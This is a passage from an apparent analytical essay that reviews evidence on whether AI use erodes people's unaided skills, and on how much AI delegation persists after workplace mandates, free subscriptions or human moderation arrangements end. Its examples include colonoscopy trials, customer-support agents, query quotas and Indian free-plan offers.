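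Neither Norwegian group shows a clear lasting change, but the intervals don't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the lower limit of 0.76 corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The Norwegian and Polish intervals also overlap. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two estimates about one time in thirteen, so the Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish one.

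Pedersen and colleagues planned for an 87 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in each group. With the sample sizes they reached, a standard calculation puts that chance at about 70 per cent for the experienced doctors and a little over 40 per cent for the others. By the same method, the trial had almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting a lasting 6-point loss among experienced doctors, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a 3-point loss. A large lasting loss is therefore unlikely in this group, but a small one is quite possible.

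The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which doctors most easily overlook. If AI use makes doctors less attentive to these small polyps, the effect would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas the Polish doctors found per examination did not fall, which fits this explanation, but such adenomas are too rare for this to be strong evidence.

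Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI use lowers unaided performance but that the effect disappears once the AI is removed. That would reconcile the two results. The experienced doctors' examinations after removal took place, on average, about four months later than those with AI, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks would hardly show. Testing this explanation would require measuring the same doctors' unaided performance both while they still used AI on other days and after it was removed, which no one has yet done.

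The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose. They found no more polyps with AI than before, perhaps because they paid little attention to its marks, so the shock was weak for them. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but their later examinations came an average of 17 months after their first ones. They might have improved over that time anyway, which could hide a loss.

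If the Polish fall was real, lower effort explains it better than lost skill. Each doctor did an average of about 39 AI-assisted examinations in the period analysed, compared with about 181 for each experienced doctor in Norway. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss the idea that the doctors were getting worse for reasons unrelated to AI, but it applies equally to loss of skill through AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

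Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced and improved faster among those already good at it. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the harm is, which seems right for colonoscopy.

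### Worse results minutes after using AI

Lower effort is easier to see in experiments that last only a few minutes, because people have little time to forget a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, describes three such experiments with 1,222 participants in total, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. One group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

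| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. This and other checks removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

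Skipping explains only part of the gap. If the AI groups had skipped as rarely as the control groups, and solved the extra problems at their usual rate, the gap would have shrunk by about two fifths in each experiment. The rest could come from carelessness, which is also a form of lower effort, or from lack of practice. The control group had just worked through a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, which gave them practice that people who copied answers missed.

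Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who had spent ten minutes getting answers from the AI had little reason to start working them out alone. An employee whose client is waiting for the figures has a much stronger reason. Paying half of the participants for each correct answer would have shown how much of the performance loss remains when people have a reason to try.

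In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But participants had chosen how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. Those who ignored it had no more help than the control group, so they must have been more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups' earlier test scores did not differ significantly.

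In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) gave 67 people a chatbot and took it away three times over a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

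Both figures come from the end of a session, just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the change as a fall from before the study started. People's accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, and it fell by only 6.8 points over the month. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so accuracy may not have fallen at all.

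Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness made them worse just after using the AI. This is plausible, but the 8.5-point difference between the two drops could also be chance. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from boredom with a third 40-minute session. The loss was almost entirely in spotting fakes, while accuracy on real items held steady. People would produce that pattern if they had stopped looking closely and accepted whatever looked normal.

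About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at the task. People who don't notice that they are doing worse have no reason to practise, even when practice would quickly help.

### Learning something new with AI

People who use AI to learn something new have no old skill to lose, but they may learn less than they would have on their own. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in 2026 with 52 software engineers using a programming library that was new to them. On a later quiz without AI, engineers who had worked with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked unaided. The AI group was not significantly faster at the programming work.

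*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Only 52 people took part, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Engineers who had handed the work to the AI scored lowest. They finished a task having learned less about the library than the others, but they did not become worse programmers during the experiment. They could presumably have learned the library later in the usual amount of time.

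Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite average effect among 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from the half of sessions that allowed AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. About a week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

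By these estimates, about 76 per cent of the advantage remained after the week. The calculation is similar to the persistence share, but it measures students' knowledge rather than their AI use. Some of the initial gain may have come from cheating rather than learning, because the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain at most about a third of that gain.

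How students used the AI seems to have mattered. About half of those who used it mainly asked for explanations, and about a third mainly had it do the work. With AI, the students who had it do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than those of the control group, which never had access. A week later, when they wrote alone, their essays were only 0.02 standard deviations better. Most of the improvement evidently came from the AI, but handing over the work for a single session did no measurable harm to their later writing.

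The engineers and the students may have fared differently because they had to learn different things. A student can learn part of what the test covers by reading a chatbot's explanation of carbon capture. Learning a programming library takes practice at finding and fixing one's own mistakes, and the assistant made that practice unnecessary. The students could also earn lottery tickets for correct answers, which gave them a reason to learn from the AI's explanations.

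*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also compares its result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which averaged a gain in learning of 0.18 standard deviations. Some of the estimates were losses, many of them from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. In one experiment, secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers partly prevented this loss, according to Liu and colleagues. Comparing the two versions gives stronger evidence than comparing types of user, because the researchers decided which version each pupil got.

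Workers can also learn from AI without trying to. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) summarise their study with Lindsey Raymond of 5,179 customer-support agents. About 1,300 of them got an AI system that suggested replies during conversations, and they could use, change or ignore the suggestions. These agents resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced or least productive fifth gained up to 35 per cent.

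During unexpected outages, agents who had been using the system did better than agents who had never had it, which suggests they had learned some of the good answers it had shown them. The employer introduced the system in stages and did not assign it at random, so some of this advantage may reflect which agents got it first. The agents also knew the system would be back, so the outages show what they had learned by then but not how long they would remember it.

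In all these cases the AI gave people some practice or information, and they kept part of it. The agents still had to choose a reply and carry on the conversation. If a later system answered customers by itself, the agents would have much less chance to learn, and the result from the outages would no longer apply.

### Accountants who lost their software

Studies of AI use over minutes or months may show little about what happens after years of it. The closest case of long-term use involves older software that did an entire task by itself. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examined a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, a specialised program had tracked the company's fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculated their depreciation. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general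 accounting system that did not do this automatically.

The accountants now had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. They found that they had lost some of the necessary expertise during the years of automation, which nobody had needed to notice while the program worked. They had to relearn complex procedures and felt that the risk of mistakes was high. This was a serious worry because accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports.

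The evidence comes from 18 interviews between November 2016 and April 2017, one to two years after the change. Only three of the first thirteen people interviewed mentioned the old program, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested the accountants before the company installed the program or counted their mistakes after it was gone, so the size of the loss is unknown. Over ten years, the company had probably also hired some staff who had never done the work by hand.

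This is nevertheless the only study here in which people lost a system they had relied on for years and had to work without it. They managed, with difficulty, by relearning the work and finding ways to cope. A model without a threshold would predict this recovery, but it also depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The company had removed the easy option of going back to automation, and the depreciation rules were written down. A skill that consists mainly of judgement would be harder to rebuild if nobody still had it.

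*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a later article by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), describes skill loss through automation as self-reinforcing, much as in the models. But the accountants had to work manually in 2016, so their work then does not show whether they would have gone back to the program if they could.

### Which people did worse, and for how long

The findings look contradictory until one sorts them by how people used the AI and when researchers tested them.

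| People | Time with AI | What the AI did | Unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults doing fractions or reading | 10–15 minutes | Mostly gave answers | At once | Worse |
| Engineers new to a library | One learning task | Varied by user | After the task | Worse |
| Students new to a topic | Up to 35 minutes | Mostly explained | At once and a week later | Better both times |
| Adults judging news | Three sessions in a month | Argued for an answer | At the end of each session | Worse by the last session |
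| Customer-support agents | Varied | Suggested replies | During outages | Better than agents without AI |
| Polish doctors | About 3 months | Marked spots on some days | On other days | Worse |
| Norwegian doctors | At least 100 examinations planned | Marked spots | In the months after removal | No clear change |
| Finnish accountants | Over 10 years | Did the whole task | 1–2 years after removal | Had to relearn |

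Longer exposure did not reliably bring larger losses. People did worse after 15 minutes with GPT-5, while experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear change after months with detection software. This pattern makes much more sense if the short experiments mostly measured lower effort and missed practice, which don't require long exposure, than if they measured lost skill. Scaling up their results would therefore be a poor way to predict the effects of a year of AI use.

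What people can lose depends on their experience. Beginners can miss out on learning a skill, as the engineers did, or learn it faster, as the weakest support agents did. Experts benefit less from AI, and the skill they already have can fade. The only measured decline among experts is the Polish one, and that result is among the most open to other explanations. The accountants are a clearer case of lost expertise, though nobody measured the loss.

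People generally did better afterwards when the AI had explained something or shown them a good example, and worse when it had only given answers. Most of this evidence comes from people who chose how to use the AI, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, but participants in the mathematics experiment did not choose, and the result was similar. An employer who temporarily mandates AI use would therefore probably do less damage by requiring staff to attempt a draft first than by having them accept the AI's finished drafts.

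Several of the losses appeared either within minutes of using AI or while people were still using it on other days. Only two studies tested people a week or more after AI was removed. The study of students found a gain, and the study of Norwegian doctors found no clear change. This could mean that most losses fade quickly. But these two studies also involved different tasks and types of AI from the others, and neither found a significant initial loss, so they couldn't track recovery from one.

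Only the accountants' case followed people who reported a real loss of skill after the tool was permanently gone, and it relied on their memories. The news experiment tested people again two weeks later but gave them the chatbot back each time. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and the Polish study did not test recovery. None of this evidence shows anyone falling below the theoretical level below which practice no longer restores skill, but a study that tests people only once could not detect such a fall.

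These studies also did not test whether people who do worse unaided go on to delegate more, which is the most important question for hysteresis. Liu and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Once someone has seen AI finish a task in seconds, doing it alone feels slower and harder than it used to, so the person turns to AI again. Lower effort could then keep people delegating even if they had lost no skill.

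A simple extension of the fraction experiments could test this. The researchers could invite participants back a week later, offer half of them money for correct answers, and let everyone choose whether to use the AI. If the people who had used it before still solved fewer problems when paid to solve them alone, they would have lost some skill or failed to learn it. If they solved just as many but chose the AI more often, the brief exposure would have changed their preferences without affecting their ability.

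## What remains after AI mandates and free offers end

In 2025 and 2026, employers and AI companies pushed far more people towards AI than any experiment has. Employers required staff to use it and tracked their use, while AI companies gave away subscriptions for a year or longer. Some employers have since reduced their requirements, and the earliest free subscriptions are now running out. These changes have not yet provided a clean measurement of how much delegation remains after a push. In the closest case, a company halved its requirement, and total use fell by almost a third while work-related use hardly changed.

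### What employers required

Some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use) or to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report cited in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Others include AI in performance reviews. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on AI but gives them no credit for time saved.

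Rankings added to the pressure, even where management had not set them up. *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete* (2026) describes one employee's ranking of more than 85,000 colleagues, which gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Amazon staff had a similar unofficial ranking called Kirorank. *Amazon deletes devs’ tokenmaxxing leaderboard to minimize costs* (2026) reports that some of them created AI agents to do unnecessary tasks and raise their scores. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, found that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce were also deliberately wasting tokens.

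Both rankings were gone by the end of May 2026. An Amazon senior vice-president reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026). But Amazon kept pushing AI use in a weaker form. Under its revised guidelines for engineers, usage is not the goal, but AI remains central to the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company has kept the metrics despite their flaws.

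Meta went further in September 2026, when it told engineers that it would not judge their work by token counts or dashboards of AI adoption and removed "usage of AI" from its review criteria. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports Meta's reply that it had always assessed people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, which some employees dispute. If those employees are right, a very large employer ended a push for AI use on a known date, and its logs would record what staff did next. Meta does not appear to have published any such figures, and it changed the rule for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

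Other companies have stopped pushing employees to use AI and now limit their use. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding by April and now caps each employee at $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Walmart has capped use of its in-house agent, while Databricks still gives its engineers an unlimited budget. SemiAnalysis describes a cybersecurity company with softer monthly limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff.

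When an employer caps token use, staff may cut waste or move the same tasks to a cheaper model, so a drop in use doesn't mean they have gone back to working unaided. Because these employers have gone from encouraging AI use to limiting it, their spending can't show how much delegation would remain if a mandate simply ended.

### A target cut from 200 queries to 100

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025. In the first month, 14.8 per cent of them tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. People who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had used the assistant at least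 once.

Most of those who did use it stopped once they had met the target. Queries were also concentrated in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31 per cent either repeated one the same person had already submitted that month or were unrelated to work.

In July 2025, after complaints about the time this took, head office lowered the target to 100. It told the branches in an informal memo, which some treated as binding and others as guidance. As a result, 19 branches switched at once and eight switched later, while 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

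| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users submitting exactly the target | 12% | 11% |
| Active users exceeding it by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent, and about 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by fewer than 3, a drop that could be due to chance. In the eight branches where the researchers could observe sales results, sales staff sold 7 per cent more.

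The estimate for work-related queries is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of about 12 a month to a rise of about 6. The branches that later switched had averaged 63 such queries a month, so a fall of 12 would be a loss of almost a fifth. When Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, the estimated fall became larger and marginally significant.

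Work-related use may have held up because staff had come to find the assistant useful. But the mandate was still in force, and three quarters of active users submitted no more than 110 queries under the lower target, so many of them may have continued because of the rule. The quarter who went well beyond 100 are better evidence that some use no longer depended on the requirement. A few of them may still have been following the old rule, since a small cluster remained near 200 after the cut. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may have kept using the old target as a benchmark, which would be a lasting but useless effect of the original mandate.

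A work-related query is not necessarily delegation either. Before the cut, about 91 per cent of queries in the branches that later switched were requests for information or advice, and only 7 per cent were requests for the assistant to produce something. After the cut, the share of requests to produce something rose. Delegation may therefore have risen while the company's count of AI use fell by 30 per cent.

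### How padding distorts the persistence share

Suppose another employer sets the same target of 200 queries a month and later drops it completely. During the mandate its staff submit 200 queries each, of which 62 are padding and 138 are genuine. Afterwards they submit 56, all genuine. Colleagues who never had the mandate submit 20 throughout. The persistence share depends on which queries one counts:

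all queries: (56 − 20) / (200 − 20) = 36/180 = 20%

genuine queries: (56 − 20) / (138 − 20) = 36/118 = 31%

Padding inflates the measured rise in AI use during a mandate or free offer, then disappears when the mandate or offer ends. Raw usage counts therefore overstate how readily people give up AI.

The raw count can also overstate how much use remains. Staff may keep padding after the mandate officially ends if they suspect that managers still look at the numbers. With 30 padded queries a month left over, the raw count would give 66/180, or 37 per cent, although genuine use had not changed. Amazon's position that flawed metrics still count could easily lead staff to keep padding.

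Token counts are a worse measure of delegation than query counts. An agent left running on a pointless task can use more tokens than a person's real work does in a week, and a new model may need more or fewer tokens for the same job. A researcher with only a company's token bill could not tell whether delegation had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Access and use at Alibaba

Counting licences is even more misleading, because many people with access to AI rarely use it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 5,940 customer-service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, all with less than a year in the job. They randomly gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit before sending or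 ignore.

Agents with access used a suggestion in only 21.5 per cent of their chats, although a count of licences would have shown 100 per cent adoption. Almost 18 per cent never used one, and 6 per cent used one in every chat.

Use of the assistant grew over the four weeks. The growth came from suggestions that agents sent unchanged, while the rate of editing stayed about the same. Sending a suggestion unedited is close to delegation as defined here, although an agent may read it carefully first. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings tended to use the assistant more, so the agents who delegated most probably had the least skill to rely on without it.

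The experiment had a proper comparison group and a good measure of delegation. But the push to use AI never ended, because Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment finished.

### Free subscriptions in India

Three AI companies gave away subscriptions in India in 2025. In July, Perplexity, an AI search company, began offering a free year of its Pro plan to the 360 million customers of the phone operator Airtel. OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid version of its chatbot, on 4 November, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (Bordoloi, 2025) reports that Google offered customers of Airtel's rival Jio eighteen free months of its AI Pro plan, worth ₹35,100.

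Of the free offers, Perplexity's in India is the furthest along. CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026), a Chinese financial-news item, gives estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower. Perplexity had about 2.6 million monthly users in India before the offer, 22 million at the peak and 14 million in July 2026. New downloads fell by more than 90 per cent after sign-ups closed in January.

On these figures, (14 − 2.6) / (22 − 2.6), or 59 per cent, of the increase remained in July. This is not a persistence share, because most users' free year had not ended. People signed up between July 2025 and January 2026, so their free years end between July 2026 and January 2027. The drop from 22 to 14 million happened almost entirely while the plan was still free, so the price can't explain it. Many people presumably claimed the offer because it cost nothing, tried the app and lost interest.

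Perplexity's revenue from its Indian app rose by about 60 per cent after sign-ups closed. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) says that revenue is rising despite the end of the free offer, but renewals can't account for the growth in the first half of 2026 because nobody's free year ended before July. More likely, some people who had missed the offer bought the plan. Renewals could have contributed from mid-July, when daily revenue was still above its level late in the promotion. CFi.CN takes the rise as an early sign that people who get used to good AI for free will pay for it, but acknowledges that the data can't separate people who chose to pay from those who forgot to cancel.

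There is no comparison group either. Jio's customers would have been the obvious choice, but they had Google's offer, and OpenAI's offer was open to users across the country.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, and the rest end a year after each person signed up, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) explains. The plan then renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. By early December, only people who signed up in the first month had reached renewal, and no figures on how many kept the plan appear to be public. Google's free plans last until at least the spring of 2027.

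Prices and conditions have not returned to what they were before the offer, either. Some subscribers who try to cancel ChatGPT Go are offered three months at ₹99 a month, according to *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala). OpenAI has also decided to show ads to Indian users of both the free version and Go, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026). Users who keep Go at ₹99 are therefore still responding to a discount, while the free version that others return to differs from the one they left.

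Student offers have a similar problem. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free use of ChatGPT Plus until the end of May. The offer ended just before the summer break, when students have few essays to write and would have used the chatbot less anyway.

Retention among people who chose to pay from the start provides a rough benchmark. After six months, 71 per cent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers were still paying, as were 62 per cent for Claude Pro and 49 per cent for Perplexity Pro, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* (January 2025). People who received a free plan are probably less attached to it. But subscriptions are a poor measure of delegation, because people who cancel can keep using the free version or a competitor, while others may forget to cancel and pay for an assistant they never open.

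### Why companies give AI away

An AI company can profit from offering a free year even if most people leave at the end. In a made-up example, each user costs ₹100 a month to serve, so a free year costs ₹1,200 per user. A user who then pays ₹399 a month brings in ₹299 after costs. If paying users stay for an average of 20 months, each is worth ₹5,980, and the offer breaks even if about one in five free users starts paying.

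Such offers are more attractive to companies when switching is a nuisance for customers. Suppose a competing assistant is just as good and costs ₹299 a month, ₹100 less than a user pays now. To switch, she would have to transfer her saved chats and instructions and learn a new layout, which she would pay ₹1,000 to avoid. She switches only if she expects to use the new assistant for more than ten months, so her present supplier can charge more than its competitor without losing her straight away. The economist Paul Klemperer analysed such markets in the 1980s. Companies that expect to profit from customers later compete hard to win them now, which pushes the first price down, sometimes to zero.

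Free offers can also break this kind of lock-in. A free year from the competitor would save the user ₹4,788, far more than the ₹1,000 it costs her to move. OpenAI's discount looks like a response to this threat. It may appear after a user complains about the price in the cancellation survey and names Gemini, Google's chatbot, as the alternative. The company can thus cut the price for people who are about to leave and keep charging everyone else in full, including those who have forgotten about the subscription, much as some people in the Bing trial forgot to switch back.

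These switching costs tie people to one supplier and not to AI, so someone who leaves for Gemini may delegate as much as before.

### A trial offer followed for two years

The best-measured case of a free offer that ended concerns image-editing software. *Longer or shorter?* (Zhang and Duan, 2025) describes an experiment with 680,588 people from about 190 countries who registered with one company in July and August 2022. The company randomly offered them three or seven free days of its paid features. They had to enter a payment card to start the trial, and the plan renewed at full price unless they cancelled. The researchers tracked payments until July 2024.

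| Share of all users in the group | Three-day offer | Seven-day offer |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 0.856% | 0.951% |
| Paid as soon as it ended | 0.224% | 0.241% |
| First paid later | 0.144% | 0.205% |
| Paid at some point in two years | 0.368% | 0.445% |

The four extra days raised the number of people who ever paid by about a fifth and average spending by about a quarter. The absolute increase in paying users was tiny, roughly 8 for every 10,000 people who got the longer offer, because fewer than 1 per cent started a trial.

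Almost four fifths of the difference came from people who first paid some time after the trial. When the trial ended, the two groups did not differ significantly. Zhang and Duan explain this by two opposing effects. A longer trial teaches people more about what the software can do, but it also gives them time to finish the job they came for without paying. They could still return later because of what they had learned, for example when the company launched a feature for generating images with AI in November 2022. Users with the longer trial responded more to that launch, while those with the shorter trial responded more to a 20 per cent discount the following April.

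If the same applies to AI subscriptions, counting subscribers on the day the free year ends would miss people who come back when a better model appears. A year also gives people much more time than a week to finish the work they needed the AI for. A student who uses a free plan to write her dissertation may have no reason to pay for it afterwards.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than its two-year length suggests. It counts everyone who paid at any time, so the total can only rise and would be the same whether the extra customers were still paying in 2024 or had all left by the end of 2022. The company's promotions, which were new pushes to pay, may also have prompted some of the later payments. Paying for an image editor is also different from delegating work to it. Most people kept using the free version, and the figures do not show how much of their editing they left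 to the software.

### Records that could supply a clean test

Employers and AI companies already hold most of the data for a better test. An employer with a mandate could drop it completely in a randomly chosen half of its teams and tell those teams' managers in writing that AI use no longer counts in reviews. It could measure delegation as Alibaba did, by how often people send the AI's work unedited. Comparing the two halves would show how much use depends on the mandate. Calculating a full persistence share would also require some teams that never had the mandate, which is easy to arrange before a mandate starts and almost impossible afterwards.

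OpenAI could measure how far delegation falls when the price returns by comparing what users in India asked ChatGPT to do when some had lost their free subscriptions and others had not. On 1 December 2026, a person who signed up on 20 November 2025 had already lost the free plan, while a person who signed up on 10 December still had it. They had access to the same models, lived through the same news and joined only three weeks apart, so they were probably about equally keen. The comparison would not show how much the free year had increased delegation, because both people had one.

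Alibaba may already have the data for a nearly complete test. From 20 February 2024 both groups of agents had the same assistant, and they differed only in that one group, chosen at random, had started four weeks earlier. During those weeks the gap in use was 21.5 percentage points, since the other group had no access. If the early group was using suggestions in 45 per cent of chats by June and the later group in 43 per cent, the persistence share would be 2/21.5, or about 9 per cent. This comparison would show whether earlier access alone makes agents delegate more, but not what happens when the assistant is taken away.

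## Crises, missing staff and interruptions of AI services

Employers who order staff to use AI usually keep the people who did the work before, so they can return to the old arrangement as soon as the order ends. In a crisis, those people may be missing. AI then takes over the work because nobody else is available, and whether it continues to do the work depends partly on whether those people come back. A ban or an outage is the opposite shock, since it takes AI away, and it shows who had come to rely on it.

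### Moderators sent home in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube and Facebook sent home most of the people who checked posts for rule-breaking. Both companies already used software to find suspect posts, but people often checked its findings before anything came down. YouTube then let the software remove more videos without that check, which increased delegation in the sense used here.

YouTube's transparency reports give these figures:

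| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube had expected more mistakes. It had decided that removing too much was better than leaving dangerous videos up, especially those involving children or violent extremism. The true error rate is unknown, because people appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of removals. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing penalties for videos that no person had reviewed, which gave their owners less reason to appeal.

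On Facebook, removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because the company had extended its detection software to more languages. But removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 0.9 million, and on Instagram, which Facebook owns, from 1.3 million to under 300,000. The software evidently could not handle these posts without reviewers. Facebook's appeal figures can't be used to judge accuracy, because the company could not offer appeals for part of this time.

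Both companies brought reviewers back within months. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was returning more decisions to people because the software was less precise. By the third quarter, Instagram's removals of self-harm posts were back to 1.3 million. YouTube's total removals took longer to settle. They fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter, rose above 9 million in each of the next two quarters, and were down to 6.3 million by spring 2021.

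These counts also depend on how much people upload and on changes in the rules, so they are only a loose measure of delegation. Software was the first to flag about 93 per cent of the removed videos before the pandemic and 95 per cent at the peak. The search for bad videos was therefore already mostly automated, and the crisis removed the human check.

Restoring that check was easy because the reviewers were still available. Facebook had promised to keep paying its contractors while they could not work. After the 1927 flood, cotton planters could not bring their workers back because they had moved north for good. Facebook's mistakes were also easy to see because angry users reported them.

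### Video appointments and working from home

Researchers have followed two other changes of 2020 for much longer, although neither involved AI. One is telehealth, in which patients see a doctor or therapist by video or phone, and the other is working from home.

Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, had mostly limited telehealth coverage to rural areas. It lifted the restriction in March 2020. In the second quarter of that year, almost half of the patients in its traditional programme had at least one remote appointment. By the end of 2023, about 13 per cent had one each quarter.

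That average combines specialties that differed widely. *Telehealth Has Played an Outsized Role Meeting Mental Health Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (KFF and Epic Research, 2022) compared appointments from March to August in successive years. Remote appointments for mental health and addiction hardly declined in the second year, while those for everything else fell by more than half. Epic Research later found that more than a third of mental-health appointments were still remote in late 2023.

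Barrero, Bloom and Davis have surveyed American workers every month since May 2020. Their figures from *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023) appear below, alongside figures for telehealth and moderation.

| | Before | Peak in 2020 | Later | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health and addiction appointments held remotely | Under 1% | 40% | 36% (2021) | About 90% |
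| Other outpatient appointments held remotely | Under 1% | 11% | 5% (2021) | 40–45% |
| Paid workdays at home | 7% | About 61% | 28% (mid-2023) | 39% |
| Videos YouTube removed in a quarter | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 6.3 million (spring 2021) | 3% |

The last column isn't a persistence share, because the pandemic left no unaffected group to compare with. Working from home, for instance, had been growing slowly for decades before 2020, so some of the 39 per cent would have come anyway. But three more years of that trend would account for only a small part of the rise.

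Telehealth is weaker evidence of hysteresis than the table suggests, because conditions never returned to what they were. Congress kept extending the emergency payment rules. When it let them lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, some providers suspended remote appointments for Medicare patients. Mental-health care was largely exempt because Congress had already made its telehealth coverage permanent. For other specialties, at least part of the lasting change evidently depended on continued payment.

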